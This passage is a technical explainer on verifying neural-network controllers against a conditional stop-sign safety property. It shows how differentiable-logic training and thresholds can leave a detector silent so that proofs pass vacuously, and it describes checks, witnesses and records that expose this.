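Descent therefore lowers *p* about three times as fast as it raises *q*. With a step size of 0.1, *p* falls from 0.3 to 0.205, while *q* rises from 0.05 to 0.08. The gap widens at the next step, where the slopes are 0.92 for *p* and −0.205 for *q*. If descent continues in very small steps, *p* reaches 0 when *q* is only about 0.1, so the loss is zero although the controller still accelerates.

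When descent takes small steps, *p*² − (1 − *q*)² stays constant, so the starting values determine the outcome. If *p* is less than 1 − *q*, descent makes the antecedent false. If *p* is greater, descent makes the consequent true, but the detector's score still falls. With the starting values from van Krieken and colleagues' example, *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, *p* falls to about 0.3 by the time *q* reaches 1. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have fired before training but not after.

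In practice, gradient descent changes the networks' weights, which changes *p* and *q*. If both come from a sigmoid, the imbalance at *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.05 is larger, with the slope with respect to the sigmoid's input 14 times as steep for *p* as for *q*, because the sigmoid is flatter where its output is near 0.

Other translations of "if" divide the training effort differently between the rule's condition and its conclusion. The table gives the size of each slope at the same point, and the accuracy that van Krieken and colleagues measured when they trained a digit classifier with each translation. They labelled only 1 per cent of the images and added rules such as "if both images show a 0, they show the same digit". Without the rules, accuracy was 95.0 per cent.

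| Loss | Slope in *p* | Slope in *q* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(1 − *q*) | 0.95 | 0.3 | 96.9% |
| The smaller of *p* and 1 − *q* | 1 | 0 | 96.1% |
| *p* − *q*, or 0 if *p* ≤ *q* | 1 | 1 | 97.0% |
| 1 − *q*/*p*, or 0 if *p* ≤ *q* | 0.56 | 3.3 | 94.0% |
| 1 − *q*, or 0 if *p* ≤ *q* | 0 | 1 | 90.6% |

The losses that sent at least as much gradient to the antecedent as to the consequent improved on 95.0 per cent, and the other two did worse than using no rules. With *p*(1 − *q*), 92 per cent of the total gradient went to the antecedent, and 99 per cent of that was correct because the antecedent was false. Two random digits are rarely both 0, just as most road images contain no stop sign. Lowering the antecedent is therefore usually right, and an average over all images can hide the few on which it is wrong.

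### Pressure from images without signs

Training on images without signs can also lower the detector's score on images with signs. Suppose the detector gives an open road a score of 0.02 and the controller accelerates, so *q* is 0. The loss is only 0.02, but its slope in *p* is 1, the highest it can be. A lower score is correct for this image, but the detector uses the same weights for every image, so thousands of such corrections can also reduce its score on stop signs.

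He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call this tendency *implication bias* and demonstrate it with coloured shapes. Their network predicted colours correctly until they trained it with shape labels and the rule "if it is blue, it is a circle". It then stopped predicting blue. Most of the samples were neither blue nor circular, but together they had a large effect on the gradient. When the rule was "if it is a circle, it is blue", the network made mistakes about shapes, even though it had labels for them. Labels for the antecedent may therefore not be enough to protect its detector.

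Their remedy is to give less weight to samples with a low loss, either by ignoring those below a cut-off or by squaring every loss. Squaring multiplies each gradient by twice the loss, so the open-road image above keeps 4 per cent of its gradient. In a test with one labelled photograph per class and rules about sums, accuracy rose from 19 per cent with the ordinary loss to about 86 per cent with the cut-off. In a second test, with weaker rules, the gain was less than one percentage point.

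Reweighting does not change the balance between *p* and *q* within a sample. At *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.05, squaring multiplies both slopes by 0.57, so *p* still falls about three times as fast as *q* rises.

### Teaching a network "6" through a rule

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits after removing the labels from all the 6s. They replaced those labels with the rule that an image is a 6 if it is a 9 when turned upside down. The same network classified both the original image and the upside-down one.

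They compared their own method with several others. Semantic loss falls as the network puts more probability on answers that satisfy the rule. DL2, a differentiable logic from 2019, multiplies the costs of the two ways to satisfy an "if", which gives *p*(1 − *q*) here. The first three columns of results are for images of 6s:

| Training method | Rule satisfied | Antecedent false | Consequent true | Accuracy on all digits |
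|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0% | 89.4% |
| Semantic loss | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0% | 85.5% |
| DL2 | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0% | 89.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 98.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% | 98.8% |

Trained on labels alone, the network classified 72.6 per cent of the upside-down 6s as 9s. Training with semantic loss reduced this to 3 per cent, and training with DL2 reduced it to 8.7 per cent. Both methods satisfied the rule by removing an ability the network already had, and neither network learned to recognise a 6. Li and colleagues call this *shortcut satisfaction*.

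Testing the DL2 network on ordinary 9s would not have revealed the problem, because the antecedent failed mainly on the images that the rule was about. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, of which 958 are 6s and 1,009 are 9s. A network that recognises no 6s can score at most 90.4 per cent, and this one scored 89.3 per cent. Even if all its other mistakes were on 9s, it still recognised almost nine in ten of them.

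### How the dual variables work

Li and colleagues first rewrite "if P, then Q" as "not P, or Q". Each half has a cost that is zero when that half is true. In the stop-sign notation, the costs are *p* and 1 − *q*. Instead of multiplying them, they take a weighted average:

> *w*·*p* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*)

The weights *w* and 1 − *w* are the *dual variables*. Both start at 0.5, so at first the two slopes are equal in size and *q* rises as fast as *p* falls, even when *p* is small. Training also shifts weight towards the half with the lower cost, until all of it is on the half that is easier to satisfy for that input. In the experiment, the weight for images of 6s gradually moved to "this is a 6".

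The dual variables do not rule out the shortcut. At *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.05, the loss is 0.3 for "not P" and 0.95 for the consequent, so the weight starts to move towards "not P", which is the shortcut. The method works only if the consequent improves enough before the weights settle. It also weakened the antecedent, since the network classified only 50.3 per cent of upside-down 6s as 9s, compared with 72.6 per cent without the rule.

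A later test by other researchers did not reproduce the success. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, repeated the task and added a mirror version, in which the 9s have no labels and the rule is "if the upside-down image is a 6, the image is a 9". The table shows results for the digit without labels:

| Training method | 6s: antecedent false | 6s: consequent true | 9s: antecedent false | 9s: consequent true |
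|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 33.0% | 0% | 18.1% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 96.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| Takemura and Inoue | 77.7% | 92.3% | 97.9% | 65.6% |

Li and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the data, whereas Takemura and Inoue used five passes over 10,000 samples. The shorter training may have ended before the dual variables settled, but neither paper tests this.

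DeepStochLog, an earlier system that combines neural networks with grammar-like rules, learned both digits. But on the mirror task, its network recognised 96.2 per cent of the 9s and classified only 1 per cent of the upside-down 9s as 6s, down from 81.9 per cent when trained on labels only. If the antecedent were a safety detector, it would almost never fire on the inputs that matter, while the consequent would nearly always be right. High scores on the consequent are therefore no evidence that the detector still works.

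Takemura and Inoue credit their method's results partly to a direct link between each network output and one logical statement. They acknowledge that such a link is not enough, because NeurASP, another system with this link, recognised no 6s or 9s.

### What newer differentiable logics leave open

Recent work on differentiable logics aims mainly to make the loss a better guide to whether a property holds. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls a logic adequate if the loss is low exactly when the network satisfies the property. Even an adequate logic gives a silent detector a low loss, because the detector does satisfy the property.

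Flinkow and colleagues propose a logic in which the loss for "if A, then B" is the loss for B minus the loss for A. Its slopes with respect to these two losses are equal in size everywhere and do not vanish once the property holds. This helps the search find nearby violations. But if the detector can also change, minimizing the loss keeps lowering the detector's score even after the controller behaves correctly. Their experiments do not test this, because none of their properties uses a separate detector.

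One of those properties does show how to block the shortcut. It applies to a network that recognises the visible faces of a die in a picture. For each pair of opposite faces, the network must not report both, and it must report at least one. A network that never reports any face would meet the first requirement but fail the second. A stop-sign detector could similarly be required to fire on known signs in the region.

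The experiments also show that good results in training do not guarantee a proof. With DL2, a property that separates clothing from footwear withstood attack on 99.8 per cent of test images, but the verifier proved it for only 31 per cent. With the new logic, the verifier proved it for 87.2 per cent. For a conditional property with a trainable detector, the share of proofs could also rise because the detector fires less often, so a higher share alone would not show that the controller had improved.

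### Separate, frozen and shared detectors

In the digit experiments, one network evaluates both halves of the rule, so its labels for 9s partly protect the antecedent. A separate detector that is still learning can become silent without any change to the controller. Its own labels are the main obstacle to this. On a labelled sign with *p* = 0.3, the standard label loss, −log *p*, has a slope of −3.3, which outweighs the property loss's slope of 0.95 if λ is 1. But the property loss also applies to nearby inputs that have no labels.

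Freezing the detector's weights removes this route, because the loss on any given input can then fall only if *q* rises. The engineer can also leave *p* out of the loss. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes this approach for antecedents that are conditions on the input. Training searches only the inputs that meet the condition and reduces the loss for the consequent alone. With a frozen detector, the engineer would search for inputs on which it fires and use the loss 1 − *q*. At *q* = 0.05, the slope in *q* is then −1 instead of −0.3. If the search finds no such inputs, the engineer has a warning that the detector may be silent, whereas with the loss *p*(1 − *q*) the engineer would only see a value close to zero.

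Freezing makes sense for a detector that already has good recall, but it would preserve the faults of a poor one. The 90.6 per cent in the table of losses is for a loss that, like freezing, leaves the antecedent alone. It isn't an argument against freezing a good detector, because the network in that experiment was still learning to recognise the antecedent from very few labels, and only 7 per cent of the changes to the consequent were correct.

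Some detectors share their first layers with the controller, as the right-hand-bend classifier of Cheng and colleagues does, so training can silence them even when their own layers are frozen. Suppose the two-input detector and its controller share a first layer that multiplies both inputs by a number, initially 1. If training lowers that number to 0.7, every input in *R*3 = [0, 1]² reaches the detector as a point in *R*1 = [0, 0.7]², where the detector never fires. *K*1, which always accelerates, then passes the check on *R*3, although the detector's own weights have not changed. The engineer should freeze the shared layers too, or give the detector its own frozen copy of them.

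### Safeguards during and after training

Before training, the engineer should measure the detector's recall in the region, save any witnesses, and freeze both the detector and every layer it reads from. If the detector has to keep learning, training software can usually stop the property loss from changing it, so that it learns only from its labels.

During training, the engineer should record separate figures for labelled signs in the region:

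- the share on which the detector fires
- the share on which the controller does not accelerate, whether or not the detector fires
- the share of the property loss's gradient that goes to the consequent, a measure that van Krieken and colleagues define

In the digit experiment, a single figure for how often the rule held would have hidden the shortcut, but the first two figures would have revealed it. If the detector is frozen, the first figure should not change for a fixed set of images. Any change means something the detector depends on is still being trained.

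After training, the engineer should run the saved witnesses through the detector again, which takes seconds. If none of them still makes it fire, the engineer should repeat the detector-only check. Rerunning the witnesses is worthwhile even for a frozen detector, because the network or the property may change between training and verification. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found mismatches between the training goal and the verified property even for simple robustness requirements.

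The recall measurement also needs repeating, because training can change what a network recognises without silencing it. Takemura and Inoue describe a task in which a network learns digits from sums such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The network can get both sums right by reading every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3. A detector that changed in this way would still fire, but on the wrong objects.

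## Finding the cause of a silent detector, repairing it and recording the result

When the detector-only check proves that a detector is silent, the fault may lie in the detector, in its translation for the verifier, in the region or in the threshold. Running the detector on labelled stop signs is the quickest way to tell these apart. The engineer should start with the copy of the detector that the verifier reads, using the same input scaling as the query:

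| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The detector does not fire on its own test set | The detector, its input scaling or the encoding |
| It fires on the test set but not in the region | The region |
| It fires in the region, but only at a lower threshold | The threshold |

The order matters because a scaling error can look like a badly chosen region or a threshold that is too high.

### The detector, its scaling and its encoding

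If the verifier's copy never fires on the test set, the engineer should run the original detector on the same images in the training software. If the original doesn't fire either, it has not learned to recognise signs. Xie and colleagues came to believe this about their traffic-sign detectors. The detector needs more labelled signs, a larger network or higher-resolution images. The engineer should retrain it on labels alone, because training on the property can silence it again.

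If the original detector fires and its translated copy does not, the translation is at fault. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers check such a copy, usually in ONNX format, and that ONNX does not formally define what its operations compute. Its documentation describes convolution, the main operation in most image networks, in one sentence. Two programs can therefore interpret the same file differently.

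Scaling errors are easy to make. Suppose the sensor in the two-input example records each number from 0 to 100, and the car's software divides by 100 before running the detector. An engineer who writes the region's limits as 0 to 1 and also includes the division in the query has scaled the inputs twice. The detector then receives numbers no higher than 0.01, and its highest score is 0.01.

Writing the scaling into the specification makes this mistake easier to see. In an example by Daggitt and colleagues, a `normalise` function converts the inputs, so the engineer can state the safety conditions in metres. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system that uses the same language, loads the scaling statistics from an external file to keep the specification consistent with training.

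The query may still be wrong. To test it, the engineer can fix every input to the values of one test image that scores well above the threshold. If the verifier then returns UNSAT instead of SAT, the query is faulty.

### The region

If the detector fires on its test set but not in the region, the engineer should count the labelled signs in the region. If there are none, the region may exclude signs by mistake, and the engineer can fix this by widening or moving the region.

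If the region does contain signs, the detector has a blind spot there. The square [0.8, 0.85]² consists entirely of signs, but the highest score in it is 0.7, so the detector is silent. The same detector recognises 62.5 per cent of the signs in *R*3 = [0, 1]². Widening the square to *R*3 would produce a witness but would not help the detector recognise the signs it missed. To recognise those, it needs a lower threshold or training on similar signs.

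### The threshold

The highest score in the region shows how far the threshold would have to fall before the detector could fire, but the scores of genuine signs matter more for choosing a new threshold. In *R*2 = [0, 0.85]², genuine signs score from 0.6 to 0.7, so the detector fires on all of them if the threshold is 0.6. *K*3, which accelerates at every genuine sign but passed on *R*2 when the threshold was 0.8, now fails at (0.85, 0.85). *K*2, which brakes at every sign, still passes.

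The lower threshold also adds false alarms. The firing set grows from 0.17 to 8.8 per cent of *R*2, and signs make up only about 4 per cent of it. The false alarms will affect the car's behaviour if it uses the detector while driving. Even if the detector appears only in the property, they may make a good controller fail it.

Developers often choose a threshold for its false-alarm rate. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) ran an airborne wildfire detector on recordings of flights without fires and set the threshold to meet a required average rate. An engineer who lowers such a threshold has to measure the rate again.

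### When silence is acceptable

A detector should be silent in a region that is meant to exclude the hazard. *R*1 = [0, 0.7]² contains no genuine signs, so firing there would be a false alarm. The engineer should then state the silence as a separate property:

> for all *x* in *R*1, *d*(*x*) < 0.8

Proving the separate property that the detector never fires in *R*1 shows that it raises no false alarms there. The engineer should record the original conditional property as vacuous in *R*1. If a new version of the detector fires in *R*1, the separate property will fail, whereas the conditional one may still pass.

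Evidence that a region contains no signs must come from outside the detector, because the property "the detector never fires here" also holds on [0.8, 0.85]², where every input is a sign. For *R*1, the evidence is the definition of a genuine sign. For camera images, it could be human labels or a simulator's record of where the signs are.

### Why a less sensitive detector is easier to verify against

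An engineer whose property fails can often obtain a proof by shrinking the region or raising the threshold. Neither change can ever turn a pass into a failure. Suppose the property holds on *R* at threshold *t*, and consider a smaller region *R*′ inside *R* and a threshold *t*′ that is at least *t*:

1. Take any input *x* in *R*′ with *d*(*x*) ≥ *t*′.
2. Then *x* is also in *R*, and *d*(*x*) ≥ *t*.
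3. Since the property holds on *R* at *t*, *a*(*x*) ≤ 0.

So the property holds on *R*′ at *t*′. The same argument applies when the detector changes. If the new detector fires only on inputs where the old one fired, every controller that passed before still passes. Verifying a controller is therefore at least as easy with a detector that misses more signs and adds no false alarms.

Witnesses carry over in the opposite direction, because an input that makes the detector fire in *R*′ at *t*′ also makes it fire in *R* at *t*. The strongest evidence therefore combines a proof for a large region and a low threshold with a witness in a small region at a high threshold.

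Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, prove a similar result for a network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen class. Their property has a confidence condition in place of the detector, and requires that if the network is confident about an input, it gives all nearby inputs the same class.

For a network from the ACAS Xu aircraft benchmark, their tool timed out after two hours at a confidence threshold of 0.6. It took 6,742 seconds to prove the property at 0.7 and only 182 seconds at 0.99. They warn that such a proof is vacuous if no input in the region reaches the required confidence. A quick check found inputs that did so for their other three networks, but not for the aircraft network. The 182-second proof may therefore be vacuous, although the check examined too few points to confirm this.

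An engineer can legitimately shrink the region if they keep a witness inside it and report the region that remains. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that tries to prove a rule about a network over a whole region. If that fails, the tool narrows the region around one input known to satisfy the rule's condition. The resulting proof isn't vacuous, but it may cover little more than that input.

### Reporting several thresholds

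A verdict at one threshold does not show whether the controller passed because it behaves well or because the detector rarely fires. The engineer should report the verdict, the size of the firing set and the recall at several thresholds. For *R*3 the results are:

| Threshold | Share of *R*3 that fires | Recall | *K*1: always accelerates | *K*2: brakes when *x*1 is above 0.5 | *K*6: accelerates when the score is below 0.8 |
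|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 39% | 100% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 0.6 | 24% | 100% | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| 0.8 | 11% | 62.5% | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 0.9 | 5.25% | 28% | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | Holds | Holds | Holds |

*K*2 and *K*6 both pass at 0.8, although *K*6 accelerates at 37.5 per cent of the genuine signs. At 0.6, the detector fires on every sign and only *K*2 passes. The extra run at 0.6 proves that *K*2 never accelerates at a genuine sign in *R*3.

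It also helps to compare the lowest threshold at which a controller passes with the detector's highest score in the region, which is 1 on *R*3. *K*2 passes from 0.5 upwards, so at any threshold from 0.5 to 1 its pass doesn't depend on a silent detector. A proof at 0.5 and the witness (1, 1), which scores 1, are enough to establish this for the whole range. *K*1 passes only above 1, where the detector can't fire, so no threshold gives it a meaningful pass.

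A binary search can find the lowest passing threshold because the verdict can change only once as the threshold rises. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, did this for a network that assesses credit risk. They found in 45 seconds that small changes to an applicant's data could not change the network's answer when its confidence was above 0.75.

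The researchers also tested a network that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They required that changing a defendant's ethnicity not alter a confident prediction. The tool found counterexamples at confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 and a proof at 0.999. Because the tool approximates confidence, the researchers ran the network on a counterexample and found that the network's actual confidence was 0.969. They do not report an input with confidence above 0.999, so the proof might cover no inputs. They acknowledge that a high threshold can make a network with low confidence vacuously safe.

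In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) verify a network by narrowing down the lowest confidence threshold at which a given change to an image can never alter the network's answer. They measure confidence as the gap between the two highest scores. By definition, the property fails at every lower threshold, so some inputs have confidence at or arbitrarily close to the reported value. Showing that any input exceeds that value requires a separate check. They assume that the network assigns at least one input to each class, but that input may have low confidence.

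### Building a region around known signs

An engineer can avoid some silent detectors by choosing a region that is certain to contain signs. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical definition, so the most common approach is to take a small region around each training example. A region around a labelled sign always contains that sign, but covers only close variations of it.

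Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) build larger regions in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. They use an image's *embedding*, the 512 numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. For the class "truck", they collect the images that the classifier labels as trucks and record the lowest and highest value of each number. These 512 ranges form a box, in which they check properties such as the earlier example about wheels and ears. That example's condition is that the classifier predicts "truck", which can always be met in the box because every image used to build the box meets it.

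That guarantee has a weakness if the engineer applies the method to a stop-sign detector. If the engineer builds the box from images on which the detector fires, the box will contain a witness no matter how many signs the detector misses, and the witness may be a false alarm. A second version of the method uses only correctly classified images, which removes the false alarms but still leaves out the missed signs. For a detector, it is better to build the box from all labelled signs and then check whether the detector fires on them.

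The boxes also contain combinations of values that may not correspond to any real image. The researchers found that these combinations often caused a property to fail. Their third version divides the images of each class into groups that activate similar neurons, with a separate box for each group. This gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars, and violations were smaller overall. No property failed in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes, but each of these contained only a single embedding. The researchers conclude that the properties hold only in small regions.

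Refaeli and colleagues instead add the hazard to real scenes. Their wildfire detector compares two infrared images, each 25 by 25 pixels, taken one after the other from an aircraft. They took 2,011 pairs of real images without fires and added a synthetic fire to the second image of each pair. If *b* is that second image, *T* the fire's pattern and *s* its intensity, the detector receives:

> *b* + *s* × *T*, for *s* from 1 to 2

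Every input in this region contains a fire. An extra layer in front of the detector produces the image from a single number, *s*, so the verifier searches only over *s*.

The researchers checked whether the detector's score stays at or above its value at *s* = 1 when the intensity is higher. The verifier proved this for 1,134 of the scenes (56 per cent) and found counterexamples for the other 877, taking just under four minutes on average. The property compares the score with its value at *s* = 1, not with the threshold. If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8, the property holds even though the detector never fires.

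A second property, which does use the threshold, requires the detector to fire for every position of the fire within a pixel, every amount of blur and every intensity in set ranges. The verifier, limited to four hours per case, proved the property in 548 cases, found counterexamples in 212 and ran out of time in 1,251. These total 2,011, but the description of the experiment gives 1,698.

Each of the 548 proofs shows that the detector recognises a whole range of fires against one background. But the fires are synthetic, and a second neural network generates their blur. The researchers also started the range at an intensity that the detector had handled well in earlier tests, so the proofs do not cover weaker fires.

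An engineer could similarly insert a stop sign into recorded road scenes and vary its size or brightness. Every input would then contain a sign, so the property would not need a detector, and the engineer could prove directly that the controller does not accelerate. That result would cover only the inserted signs and the chosen scenes.

### A record for *K*2 on *R*3

A record of the result should let another engineer see what the proof covers and repeat the checks. For *K*2 on *R*3 it could read:

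| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Property | If *d*(*x*) ≥ 0.8, then *a*(*x*) ≤ 0 |
| Region | *x*1 and *x*2 each from 0 to 1, with no scaling |
| Threshold | 0.8, applied directly to the detector's output |
| Detector version | Version 1: ReLU(*x*1 + *x*2 − 1) + ReLU(*x*1 − *x*2) |
| Controller | *K*2: *a* = 0.5 − *x*1 |
| Verdict | Holds at 0.8, and at every threshold from 0.5 upwards |
| Method | Calculation by hand with exact numbers |
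| Witness | (1, 1), a genuine sign with a score of 1, where *K*2 outputs −0.5 |
| Share covered | 11% of the region's area |
| Recall | 62.5%, if signs are evenly spread |
| Missed signs | *K*2 brakes at all of them |
| Does the detector matter to the verdict? | Yes: *K*2 accelerates at (0, 0), where the detector does not fire |

For a trained detector, the version should include the scaling statistics and a checksum of the weights file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The engineer should also save the witness as a file. The share covered will usually be an estimate from one of the methods in "Measuring how much of the region the detector covers", so the engineer should record its margin of error.

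The last entry comes from the controller-only check. For *K*4, which never accelerates, it would be "no".

### When a change requires a new check

The argument about regions and thresholds also shows which results survive a change:

| Change | Safety property | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller region or higher threshold | Still holds | Check again |
| Larger region or lower threshold | Prove again | Still valid |
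| New controller | Prove again | Still valid, unless the two networks share layers |
| New detector weights, scaling or number format | Prove again | Check again |

The engineer should measure coverage and recall again after any of these changes except a new controller that shares no layers with the detector.

Small changes to the detector, such as rounding its weights to save memory, may not need a full new proof. Suppose the new score differs from the old one by at most δ everywhere in the region. Whenever the new score reaches *t*, the old score is at least *t* − δ. So if the property held for the old detector at *t* − δ, it holds for the new one at *t*. A witness with an old score of at least *t* + δ remains valid.

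Some verifiers can calculate δ. Athavale and colleagues (2026) describe an existing method that tracks the difference between two networks from layer to layer. For two identical copies of a small network, bounding each copy separately and subtracting gives a difference between −1 and 1, while tracking the difference gives exactly 0. For compressed networks, *MUC-G4* (2025) instead guides the new verification with an *unsatisfiable core*, a small set of conditions that already contradict one another. A core can also reveal a silent detector, because the proof is vacuous if the core contains no condition on the controller.

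For *K*2 on *R*3, the property holds at thresholds of 0.5 and above, so it would still hold if the detector's score changed by up to 0.3. The detector would still fire at the witness (1, 1) after a change of up to 0.2, but its recall could fall to zero. For example, a new detector that scored exactly 0.2 lower everywhere would fire only on the edge of the region, where *x*1 is 1, and recall would drop from 62.5 per cent to zero.
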